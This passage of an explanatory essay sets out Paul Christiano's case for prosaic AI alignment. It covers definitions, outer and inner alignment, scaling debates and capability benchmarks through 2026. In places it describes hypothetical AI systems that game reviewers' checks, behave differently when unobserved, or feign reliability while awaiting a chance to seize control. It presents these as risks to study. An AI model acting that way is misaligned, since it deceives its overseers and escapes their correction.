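# Competitive, safe and prosaic AI: the case for aligning systems built with current machine-learning methods

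## What the position claims and where it came from

Prosaic AI alignment is an approach to AI safety research that looks for safe ways to use current machine-learning methods, because larger versions of them might produce very powerful AI without any deep new insight into how intelligence works. It focuses on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Paul Christiano, its main proponent, added the requirement that a safe way of building AI perform nearly as well as the unsafe way, or developers will not adopt it. He published the core of the view on his blog in November 2016. He then worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and later at the Alignment Research Center, according to the introduction in AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI safety.

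### How current systems learn

Engineers build a modern AI system by choosing a broad class of models, an objective that scores a model's outputs, and an optimisation process that adjusts the model to improve its score. They do not write the rules the system uses to answer a question or play a game. The models are now nearly always neural networks, which are fixed arrangements of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values. Each setting of these values gives a different program, and most of these programs are useless.

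Write θ for the whole list of adjustable values and J(θ) for the average score the model earns with them in its training situations. Gradient descent, the standard optimisation process, works out which tiny change to θ would raise J fastest, takes a small step that way, and starts again:

θ ← θ + η∇J(θ)

Here ∇J(θ) is the direction of fastest improvement and η sets the step size. Textbooks usually minimise an error instead of maximising a score, hence "descent". In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to take the actions that received higher rewards.

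Training produces a program that nobody wrote and that, for the most part, nobody understands. J depends only on how the program behaves in the training situations, so two programs that behave alike there get the same score, however differently they work inside. Much of the worry about alignment comes from this.

### What "aligned" means

Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what its employer wants. An aligned AI may also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without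 making it more aligned. The definition also does not require the AI to succeed in working out what is right. Christiano kept it narrow on purpose because he thought broader definitions included problems that were less urgent and probably called for quite different techniques.

He also called the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a trained network to try to do something, and one cannot simply infer the network's motive from its training objective. He considered "what a person wants" even more troublesome. A critic can fairly object that the programme's central term still lacks a precise definition. But the definition at least separates motive from competence, and most of the arguments about prosaic AI need that separation more than they need an exact account of either.

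Training can miss the intended motive at two points. One is the choice of objective. Outer alignment holds when the training objective is one we would be glad to see pursued. This is hard to achieve because what is easy to score is seldom exactly what people care about. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an October 2018 podcast interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Christiano's examples of easily scored objectives were profits, website visits, and presses of a button indicating that the AI did well. A system that pursues website visits may have learned its objective perfectly, but the objective is bad. A powerful optimiser will also tend to push whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values, a danger that the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* treats as well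 established.

Inner alignment holds when the trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. A company might train a programming system to do careful, honest work, using a reward that is exactly right and reviewers who check every piece of work. Training could produce a system whose objective is to do careful work, or one whose objective is to pass the checks. Both would earn the same score J during training, and the difference would appear only once the reviewers stopped looking. In practice, inner alignment failures are hard to distinguish from failures caused by a badly specified reward. *Learning Theory*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), considers models that do well on their training loss but act unsafely in a different setting, and lists both a shift in the inputs and a badly specified reward among the possible causes.

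### What makes an AI prosaic

In 2016, Christiano defined "prosaic AGI" as artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) that could replicate human behaviour without its builders having discovered any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. They would still learn which approach succeeds, fill in many details of design and training, and collect experimental data, but he doubted that any of this would change the alignment problem much. If he was right, researchers who waited for the finished system would face about the same problem with less time to solve it.

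In the 2018 interview he restated the idea from the alignment researcher's side. The AI researchers hand over a black box that takes inputs and produces outputs. Somebody specifies how good the outputs were, and over time the box adjusts to do better. An alignment researcher who can make that box safe doesn't need to care what kind of network is inside, or whether another program designed it. The form of the objective may matter, but most other details do not.

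This second version is looser than it first looks. Christiano accepted that machine-learning researchers might one day find a powerful system very different from anything they were doing in 2018, while an alignment researcher would still count it as prosaic because the same safety techniques would apply. That makes it easier for a future system to qualify, and someone who doubts that present methods will go far may feel that the definition has shifted to avoid their objection. The definition still excludes expert systems, an older kind of AI built from many hand-written facts and rules, and any AI whose designers understood its way of thinking and built it directly, because neither fits the black box. Large language models fit because their developers pretrain them on text and then improve them against scores of one kind or another.

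### Three claims

The position as a whole consists of three claims, which people often accept or reject in one piece:

1. **Plausibility.** Prosaic AI may turn out to be transformative AI.
2. **Competitiveness.** A safe design has to come close to the best unsafe alternative in performance, cost and date of arrival.
3. **Search.** For systems built with these methods, a design that is both safe and competitive is worth looking for.

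The plausibility claim is weaker than a prediction. In 2016 Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which he thought enough to justify making it the largest focus of alignment research. Under the competitiveness claim, a safe design has to match an unsafe system, called the "unaligned benchmark", and whatever it loses by comparison in money, quality or time is the "alignment tax". The claim rests on a trade-off Christiano described to 80,000 Hours. Nobody yet knows how to build AI that is both as effective as possible and robustly beneficial, so people who deploy AI have to trade one against the other, and competition pushes them towards effectiveness. He thought the way out was either for everyone to agree to hold back or for technical progress to remove the trade-off. The search claim is a bet on technical progress, which he thought somewhat more likely than not to succeed.

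The position combines a forecast about technology, a judgment of how companies and states behave, and a decision about where to put research effort. None of these entails another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, found the forecast plausible but rejected the research decision. By Christiano's account, he and MIRI disagreed only mildly about whether current methods could produce general intelligence, but sharply about whether anyone could make the result safe, which MIRI thought very unlikely, in part because a system that behaves well in training may have a different goal.

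MIRI also gave up the competitiveness claim. AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, which summarizes a 2019 conversation, says Christiano wants aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI, while MIRI has the less ambitious goal of building a narrow aligned AI without destroying the world. Such a system might carry out a single "pivotal act", an action that greatly improves humanity's position, and would not have to match its rivals at everything else. People could also drop the competitiveness condition by never building superintelligent AI, which the essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* points out would avoid an AI takeover. Neither approach requires a view on whether current methods will scale.

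A person can doubt the other two claims and still accept the search claim. Christiano expected gradient descent on large models to be one ingredient of powerful AI even if other techniques were used too, so safe ways of using it would still have some value. AI Impacts records that he also thought research on iterated amplification, his own proposal, was likely to be useful even if human-level systems do not resemble present ones. In iterated amplification, a human overseer trains an AI with the help of copies of its current version and repeats this as the AI improves. Someone who believes that governments could make every developer use a slow and costly safe design might still want a competitive one, because it would require much less of governments.

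The competitiveness claim can also stand alone. An engineer may expect the decisive breakthrough to come from an idea nobody has had yet and still think that a safe version of it will have to compete. The bleakest combination accepts plausibility and competitiveness but rejects the search. On this view, current methods lead to transformative AI and only a competitive safe design would get used, but no such design exists. Christiano argued in 2016 that a demonstration that prosaic AI can't feasibly be aligned would be extremely important, because the world would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

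So an objection to one claim may not affect the others. Evidence that current methods had stopped producing progress would not show that safe designs can be slow and still compete. A treaty that held would relieve the competitive pressure, but it would not provide a way to align neural networks.

### Origin and later uses of the word

Christiano's 2016 post argues against two common reasons for delaying alignment work. Some people thought researchers would work out how to make powerful AI safe when they got to it, and some thought nobody could do useful work before knowing what such AI would look like. Christiano replied that if prosaic AI is possible, researchers may already know roughly what it will look like, and if they cannot do useful work now, that is a bad sign.

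MIRI's researchers also thought the work urgent, but took a different approach. They hoped to understand directly the ways of thinking that training produces inside a network, so that people could reason about their alignment and perhaps design them deliberately. This led them to study decision theory, models of rational agency for an agent that is physically part of the world it acts on, and the problem of reasoning about systems that contain the reasoner. Christiano preferred to stay with existing methods until someone either solved the problem or found out why it was hard. If it proved unfixable, he thought researchers should tell the field to change course.

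He was only moderately confident in his view. Asked how the dispute would look in fifty years, he gave a 50–60% chance that his view would look clearly right relative to MIRI's, and perhaps a 10–20% chance that it would look clearly wrong. He also said that on most points his views were far closer to MIRI's than those of almost anyone else in machine learning. Most of that field saw little value in planning safety schemes for systems that did not exist yet.

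The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, republished the post in November 2018, and the word "prosaic" caught on, even inside MIRI. Evan Hubinger, a research fellow there, said his work on inner alignment took a prosaic perspective, meaning that he thought about concrete machine-learning systems. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) has a related outlook and looks for concrete technical work that people can do today to help prevent catastrophes from future advanced AI.

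Christiano intended prosaic alignment to work for very powerful AI, but some people use the term for shallow, incremental fixes to today's models, such as extra training that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous answers, and conclude that it does not address superintelligence. Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the goal as letting people build arbitrarily powerful assistants that compete with unaligned ones and only try to help. Christiano was most interested in a difficulty that arises with strong systems. A person can judge a weak AI by whether its output looks good, but that test fails once the AI understands the matter much better than the judge. Iterated amplification was his attempt at a replacement. The FAQ does not promise assistants that can prevent nuclear wars or settle which values are right.

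A different meaning appears in *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Under the heading of a "prosaic view of capable AI", it describes a concept of alignment as task reliability. An AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of fully competent ones. A language model that invents a citation is misaligned by this definition. By Christiano's, it may be aligned but mistaken, like the assistant with the apples. The reverse case matters more for safety. A system that does every task well while it waits for a chance to seize control would count as task-reliable until it acted, though it was never aligned in Christiano's sense.

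The two concepts can even lead to opposite recommendations. Jha and colleagues observe that training a model to confabulate less makes it more reliable, but that a researcher worried about takeover may object to the gain in competence unless it comes with specific safeguards. They also trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work on takeover from around 2016, including Christiano's, and find that other academics and industry researchers adopted it in the following years.

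## Whether scaled-up current methods can produce transformative AI

Anyone judging whether known learning methods might produce transformative AI first has to decide how much a method can change and still count as known. Developers changed how they train language models several times between 2020 and 2026. The claim that known methods might be enough would already be doubtful if each of these changes counted as a fundamentally new idea, but it would be impossible to refute if no change ever did.

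### Which systems count as prosaic

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that his test is whether a change alters the problem alignment researchers face, however new the engineering is. Expert systems would alter it, because nothing in them adjusts to improve a score, so a technique for choosing good scores would not apply to them.

Christiano was not very worried that someone in the 1960s might have wasted effort on aligning expert systems. He thought many of the philosophical difficulties would have been the same, and that solving alignment for one concrete technique after another would be good practice for the field.

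A language model counts as prosaic AI, even after reinforcement learning that rewards answers people like or correct solutions to problems a program can check. With tools such as a web browser or a command line, its mistakes can do more harm, since an output can delete a file, but developers still train it by scoring its behaviour and adjusting a network. The source of the score matters for alignment because automatic checks and human reviewers miss different mistakes.

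Systems that keep learning after deployment are harder to classify. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes one in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). It has a learned model of the world, a learned "value function" that rates the ideas in that model as good or bad, and a planner that uses both. Programmers write a separate reward function that supplies the training signal. Byrnes thinks all the learned parts must keep changing after deployment, because otherwise the AI could not pick up an idea in conversation and keep using it, or learn from experience when "differentiate both sides of the equation" is a useful move.

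This system fits Christiano's description of a black box, which already allows for adjustment over time. But a test before release is much weaker evidence about a system that will keep changing. Byrnes imagines an AI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years and gains more and more autonomy. Then it reads a philosophy book, revises its picture of the world, and stops valuing human lives above the lives of ants. Safety techniques that depend on inspecting a finished model would not cover this case. Techniques that supervise learning might, but the supervision would have to continue for as long as the system kept learning.

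Byrnes thinks the human brain works by the same design, so it is also the test case for brain-like AI. Its reward function can respond only to what the programmers connect it to, perhaps a button or a camera. Its value function rates concepts the AI has formed itself, including ones the reward function cannot evaluate, such as the idea that the universe is infinite. Many value functions therefore fit the same history of rewards. For example, a penalty for lying is hard to tell apart from a penalty for getting caught. This is the familiar problem of inner alignment, which suggests that the design is prosaic.

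Byrnes nevertheless expects brain-like AI to be much harder to align than language models and much more prone to scheming. When people say a new paradigm would be just another kind of machine learning, he disputes the word "just". If he is right, brain-like AI would look like a prosaic system, but most safety techniques for language models would fail on it, and by Christiano's criterion that would change the problem. Whether brain-like AI counts as prosaic therefore depends on which safety techniques carry over to it, and can't be judged from its components alone.

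The test applies in the same way to methods invented by AI, since it doesn't depend on who invented them. Byrnes doubts that language models will invent the next paradigm and expects them to help the way software libraries do. He also isn't sure he would care if they did invent it, since his concern is what happens after the new paradigm arrives. The inventor's speed does matter to someone working on prosaic alignment, because AI systems that do research quickly could leave very little time between the invention of a method that fails the test and its use.

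### Evolution as an existence proof

Christiano's main argument that current methods could plausibly scale to transformative AI is based on evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Evolution started with random genomes, kept the ones whose organisms reproduced best, varied them slightly, and repeated the process. He regards this as effectively the same technique as machine learning, because both search a very broad class of candidates for ones that do well on a simple score. On this view, existing techniques should also produce general intelligence with enough computing power, though the amount required still has to be worked out.

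Christiano's naive estimate of the computation evolution used adds up the activity of every neuron in every organism that has ever lived. Machine-learning experiments in 2018 would have needed about 10²⁰ times more computation to match that total. Christiano pointed out that computing had already grown by more than that factor. He also thought evolution had probably used more computation than engineers would need. The researcher Carl Shulman made the same point in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), calling it very implausible that people couldn't do better than completely brute-force evolution.

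The argument assumes, among other things, that a computer could supply a rich enough environment. Simulating the physical world takes an enormous amount of computation, and if intelligence depended on its fine detail, no amount of computing power for the search itself would help. Christiano replied that almost all the interesting complexity in our ancestors' surroundings came from other organisms, which a simulation of evolution already produces. The way materials break may matter to an evolving toolmaker, but an arbitrary complicated rule for breaking would have worked about as well as real chemistry. The details begin to matter when a species that is already intelligent builds technology that exploits them.

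The estimate also relies on counting neurons, so it is too low if important computation takes place while an embryo develops or inside each neuron. Christiano thought this unlikely because brains use a huge amount of energy to send electrical pulses over long distances, which would be odd if a mechanism that needed less energy did the important computation. Each pulse carries only a few bits, nearly all of them in its timing. He expected moving information around to be the main computational burden of simulating a brain, ahead of the arithmetic inside each neuron.

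Another worry is that machine-learning researchers usually fix a network's architecture and search only over the values inside it, whereas evolution searched over architectures too. If the fixed architecture is wrong, performance could level off no matter how much computing power researchers use. But they can also search over architectures, and Christiano noted that evolution's procedure for doing so isn't complicated. In the worst case they could copy it, so he treated this objection as another question about how much computing power is needed.

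Evolution may also have been very lucky. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it almost never does, so our existence is poor evidence that the process is reliable. Christiano drew his reply from a paper by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Octopuses are fairly clever, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm. If their level of intelligence required a wildly improbable step, that step either came before the worm or happened twice on one planet, which observer selection does not explain. Birds and mammals also seem to have become intelligent independently. Christiano did not rule out a lucky step between the octopus and the human, but said it would not explain why AI should get stuck at the level it had reached in 2018.

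Even if every assumption holds, the prosaic route could fail where evolution succeeded, because the search could take too much computation. Christiano worried most about traits whose benefits appear only over a long time. A certain kind of curiosity or play might help a child learn, for example, but its effect on evolutionary fitness shows only over a whole lifetime. If engineers need something equally intricate and have to simulate many human lifetimes to test each version, brute force may never find it, and somebody would have to understand it before building it.

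Estimates of the necessary computation vary enormously. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a forecasting model based partly on biological comparisons. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that its estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She thought possible bias in the model as a whole added less uncertainty than that. According to *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with the economics-minded AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, AI training computation grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the previous decade. At that pace, growing by 20 orders of magnitude would take about two decades, but spending on computers cannot keep rising so fast indefinitely.

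Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejects the biological comparison itself. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, he compared it to estimating a computer's electricity use from a human's. People who know how each uses energy can see that the two quantities are almost unrelated, and he thought anyone who knew how the first general AI would use computation would see Cotra's method the same way. Ngo replied that learning more about human evolution had moved him away from Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky's objection considerably weakens the numerical estimates. It has less force against the claim that some amount of computation would suffice, because that claim doesn't depend on a particular figure, but the claim is also too weak to support a date.

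### Learning, hand-built knowledge and scaling laws

The history of AI provides more direct evidence. In 2016 Christiano wrote that one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require people to understand how to think. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, similarly urged researchers to prefer methods that make good use of growing computing power. A standard example is AlexNet, a neural network that beat traditional image-recognition methods in 2012.

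Christiano also applied the exercise to the past. He guessed that a researcher forced in 1990 to describe a concrete way to build general AI could easily have put 10–20% of their probability on the kind of system Christiano later called prosaic. Safety techniques designed then for such systems would still have applied in 2018. He admitted that hindsight makes this sort of exercise unreliable. The history is also biased, because machine learning succeeded first at tasks with plentiful data and easily measured success, and running a ministry or choosing a research programme offers neither.

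Scaling laws make the same evidence quantitative. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss L, the average error in predicting the next fragment of text. When they raised the computation C and chose the size of the model well, the loss followed a simple curve:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is small, so loss falls steadily, but each reduction takes a large increase in computation. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Because the trend was regular, developers could predict a larger model's loss before training it.

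The formula cannot hold forever. Over 20 orders of magnitude it would cut the loss to a tenth, but nobody can predict the next word of a novel with anything like that certainty. Loss also differs from ability, since a small improvement in predicting text may come from better spelling or better reasoning, and the formula does not distinguish them. Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the 2020 paper found different curves for two types of network, the older LSTM and the transformer used in today's language models. He infers that a very different learning algorithm would have yet another curve, making the existing ones irrelevant. Scaling laws support the plausibility claim by showing that scaling up reliably brings some improvement, but they leave open whether it would produce everything that transformative AI needs.

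### The record to late 2026

Three measurements cover the period well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve.

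| System | Date | METR 50% horizon | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | – | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 | 62.7% |

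The 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, grew about two-hundredfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days from 2024 on, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's stricter 80% horizon at 4.2 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can't reliably measure the newest systems. A 50% success rate is also too low for much paid work, and the tasks METR can score are tidier than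 most jobs.

Epoch's index has no such ceiling, but its points are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, and nobody knows how many more points a system would need before it transformed the economy. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) also reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day when run with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing its context. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores. The foundation does not claim that either score makes Astra a general intelligence.

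It is hard to say how much of this progress came from scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Growth in computation still contributed more to the total improvement.

New training methods appear to have mattered more after that. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out their working at length before they answer. The timing suggests a connection, but developers were also spending much more on computation in those years, and none of the three measures separates the two causes.

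Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the makers of AlexNet, who divides the history more sharply. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says research is now returning "just with big computers". People who said that scaling up the methods of 2020 would not be enough have a good case, since developers did change the methods. But reinforcement learning on a pretrained network passes Christiano's test, so its gains count as gains for prosaic AI.

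In 2016 Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%. He added that if prosaic AGI was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, a period that began in 2026. Progress since 2016 should raise anyone's estimate well above 10%. Success is still not certain, because systems could improve steadily on tests while lacking a necessary ability that the tests do not measure.

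### LeCun and Sutton on language models

Several leading researchers believe that scaling up current methods will not be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said before he left Meta in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling language models, according to the publication Transformer. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still called them "not a viable path". Some who share his conclusion think the structure of a language model can never represent the world as humans do, while others blame the way developers train it.

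Sutton objects to how current models are trained. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human examples. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations go out of date and it must keep correcting them. A model whose weights stay fixed after release can't do this. Networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton considers entirely curable.

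Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether language models are a dead end in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), and later replied to him on the same podcast. Patel argues that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, where each episode consists of predicting one fragment of text and getting a reward for a match. He compares human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still sensible to build a civilisation on. In his view, a model that has absorbed human text can then learn better from real consequences.

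The formal comparison is sound, but training on one-word episodes teaches a model nothing directly about the results of a year-long plan. Patel's case therefore depends on the second stage of training. The success of reasoning models is evidence that reinforcement learning works better on top of imitation, but not yet that models can learn on the job. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that neither kind of training can replace an architecture that learns continually, however much information the model has in its context. Byrnes also doubts that developers could convert language models into such an architecture.

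Giving a model with fixed weights the same job for a year, with notes and a large context as its only memory, would help decide between these views. Sutton is wrong about what current methods lack if the model improves as much as a capable new employee would, and right if it keeps passing longer tests but is no better at the job in the twelfth month than in the first.

Even then, Christiano's claim could survive. Oak Lab's target is a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning, which would have an objective and an optimiser like any other black box. LeCun, too, may expect the first general AI to come from deep learning of some other kind, according to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). In that essay the blogger Scott Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm would not put general AI safely far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which the expected wait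 for something grows with the time already spent waiting. If t years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of another within x years is

P = x / (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance of another advance as large within 3 years and a 50% chance within 9. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding waits are a little over 5 years and 16 years. He thinks growing numbers of researchers, and eventually AIs doing research, could shorten the actual wait.

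The formula is reliable only if t is well chosen, and Alexander gets each t from a single event. It also gives the chance of only one advance of a certain size, which helps little if general AI needs three of them. Still, the argument weakens the inference from "language models are not enough" to "there is plenty of time". Alexander also expects that once scaling slows, companies will try new ideas that are already available and use the computers they already own on whichever one works.

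### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Byrnes accepts that a new paradigm may come soon, perhaps in 5 to 25 years, but thinks it will have little in common with language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack, and that developers compensate with huge amounts of computation and engineering. Like Christiano, he reasons from the human brain. The genome that specifies it is small, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

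Byrnes locates the important algorithm in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. There are dozens of contradictory theories of how these units work. Someone with a correct and complete theory could write a simulation that did what the cortex does, but no existing simulation comes close. Byrnes concludes that a learning algorithm capable of general intelligence exists and that nobody has found it. He guesses that it could learn from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022.

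One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have made such a breakthrough. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he gives counterexamples, including wheeled suitcases, which people could have introduced long before they did. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, has carried a million-dollar prize for years and may still have a short proof.

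Other replies dispute how separate the new paradigm would be from language models. According to one comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the paradigm's first versions would be weak and inefficient, and developers might combine them with language models, in which case the paradigm would join the existing trend instead of replacing it. Another commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep beneath the cortex), suspected that language models lack an equivalent. On this view, general AI would be a language model with extra parts.

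The cortex shows that there is another route to general intelligence, but not that language models can't reach it, and *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't argue that they can't. Byrnes states his belief that no amount of reinforcement learning or surrounding software will be enough, and he expects the world to find out fairly soon. In June 2026 he clarified that he did not expect progress to stop. Chess engines get stronger every year but will never take over the world, and he thinks language models may likewise keep improving while staying bad at certain things that matter.

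So a rising benchmark score is weak evidence against him. He predicts that language models will never write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human intervention. Existing AI cannot do this, but if a descendant of today's language models did, his view would be wrong. It would be strong evidence for him if a small new algorithm learned from scratch, on little hardware, to do things the largest language models could not.

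### Yudkowsky on "Stack More Layers"

Yudkowsky calls the belief that bigger networks will be enough "Stack More Layers". Talking to Ngo in 2021, he granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for the belief, because Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had more or less predicted the model in advance. He was not persuaded that a network of the same type with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would match a human after training on 10¹³ samples. That training would take 10²⁹ operations, assuming 10¹⁶ per sample, a figure he took from Cotra's style of estimate.

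He said he had specific ideas about how general AI would arise by other means, but would not share them because publishing them would be a disservice to the Earth if they were true, and an argument based on them would be unsound if they were false. That may be a responsible policy, but it means nobody else can check his main reason.

Yudkowsky did argue publicly that GPT-3 had mastered a shallow kind of thinking and applied it very broadly. He considered its ability to recombine sentences about economics no more relevant to scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic. Ngo looked for an experiment whose result they would predict differently. He proposed giving a person of low academic ability an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's, but Yudkowsky objected that the model had learned from a different sort of material. Ngo then imagined a successor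 that could hold its own in debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that it could do so by repeating arguments it had read, without being able to do any science. Ngo observed that this made it hard to find tests on which their predictions differed.

But Yudkowsky did expect systems trained by gradient descent without much general intelligence to be worse at science than even weak human reasoners. He also thought it would be quite weird if, for a long time, AI could talk like a person and run its own company but was still not much good at science. A good test would be whether a language model, once enlarged and trained further, produces a stream of scientific results that specialists accept as new and important. If such systems could carry out long projects for years without ever doing so, that would favour Yudkowsky's distinction between breadth and depth.

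He also predicted that architectures that have trouble using more computation would likely be replaced by better ones for that reason, and he expected this to happen before scaling produced general intelligence. Such a replacement would refute "Stack More Layers" taken literally. But the prediction fits Christiano's picture better than it first appears to, because the replacement could still be prosaic if developers trained it against a score.

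### Slow forecasts

Some forecasters accept that scaling works but expect it to take decades to produce transformative AI. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest counting the core abilities an AI would need before it could, say, speed up economic growth tenfold, and comparing that with the number AI has gained over the past 10 or 15 years. Increasing computation by nine or ten orders of magnitude produced a handful of them, beginning with skill at particular games. If many remain and each requires a similar increase, developing them all will take a long time.

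Progress toward human-level AI is hard to measure. In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that AI had reached the sophistication of insects, but people disagreed about how much progress that represented. Given the same facts, some noted that an insect's brain is already well along the scale from nothing to human, while others noted that insects show almost none of the interesting features of reasoning. Christiano added that people are poor judges of which tasks need intelligence, since chess seems to require all of a person's mental abilities, yet a computation far smaller than an insect's brain plays it better than any human.

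Patel expects general AI later than many AI developers do for another reason. Firms outside software have been slow to benefit from AI, and the common explanation is that new technology takes time to spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he rejects this. He thinks the models lacked the necessary abilities, and he expected true general AI in a decade or two. One can test this on new firms, which have no old habits to unlearn. Slow adoption would be the better explanation if these firms could hand whole jobs to AI while established companies lagged behind, whereas missing abilities would be the better explanation if they also had to keep people on to supply the same skills.

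Surveys of experts also give late dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. To count as AGI, an AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could transform the economy well before that. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

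Opinion has also shifted over time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes forecasts shortening after the first reasoning models, then lengthening during 2025, and changing sharply in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. The essay finds that technical progress was much steadier than opinion. A median of 2050 is also compatible with the plausibility claim, which specifies no date. The survey asked when general AI would arrive, so a forecaster could give the same answer whether they expected it to come from a trained black box or from a method nobody has thought of yet.

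## Why alignment research should start from this case

Christiano argued in 2016 that aligning prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, even if prosaic AI had only a one-in-ten chance of being built or would arrive no earlier than 2050. He reasoned that people could start the work immediately, and that prosaic AI was most likely in the futures where early work would matter most. He also expected some of the results to apply to other designs, and thought that even a failure could teach people something they urgently needed to know.

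### Working before the system exists

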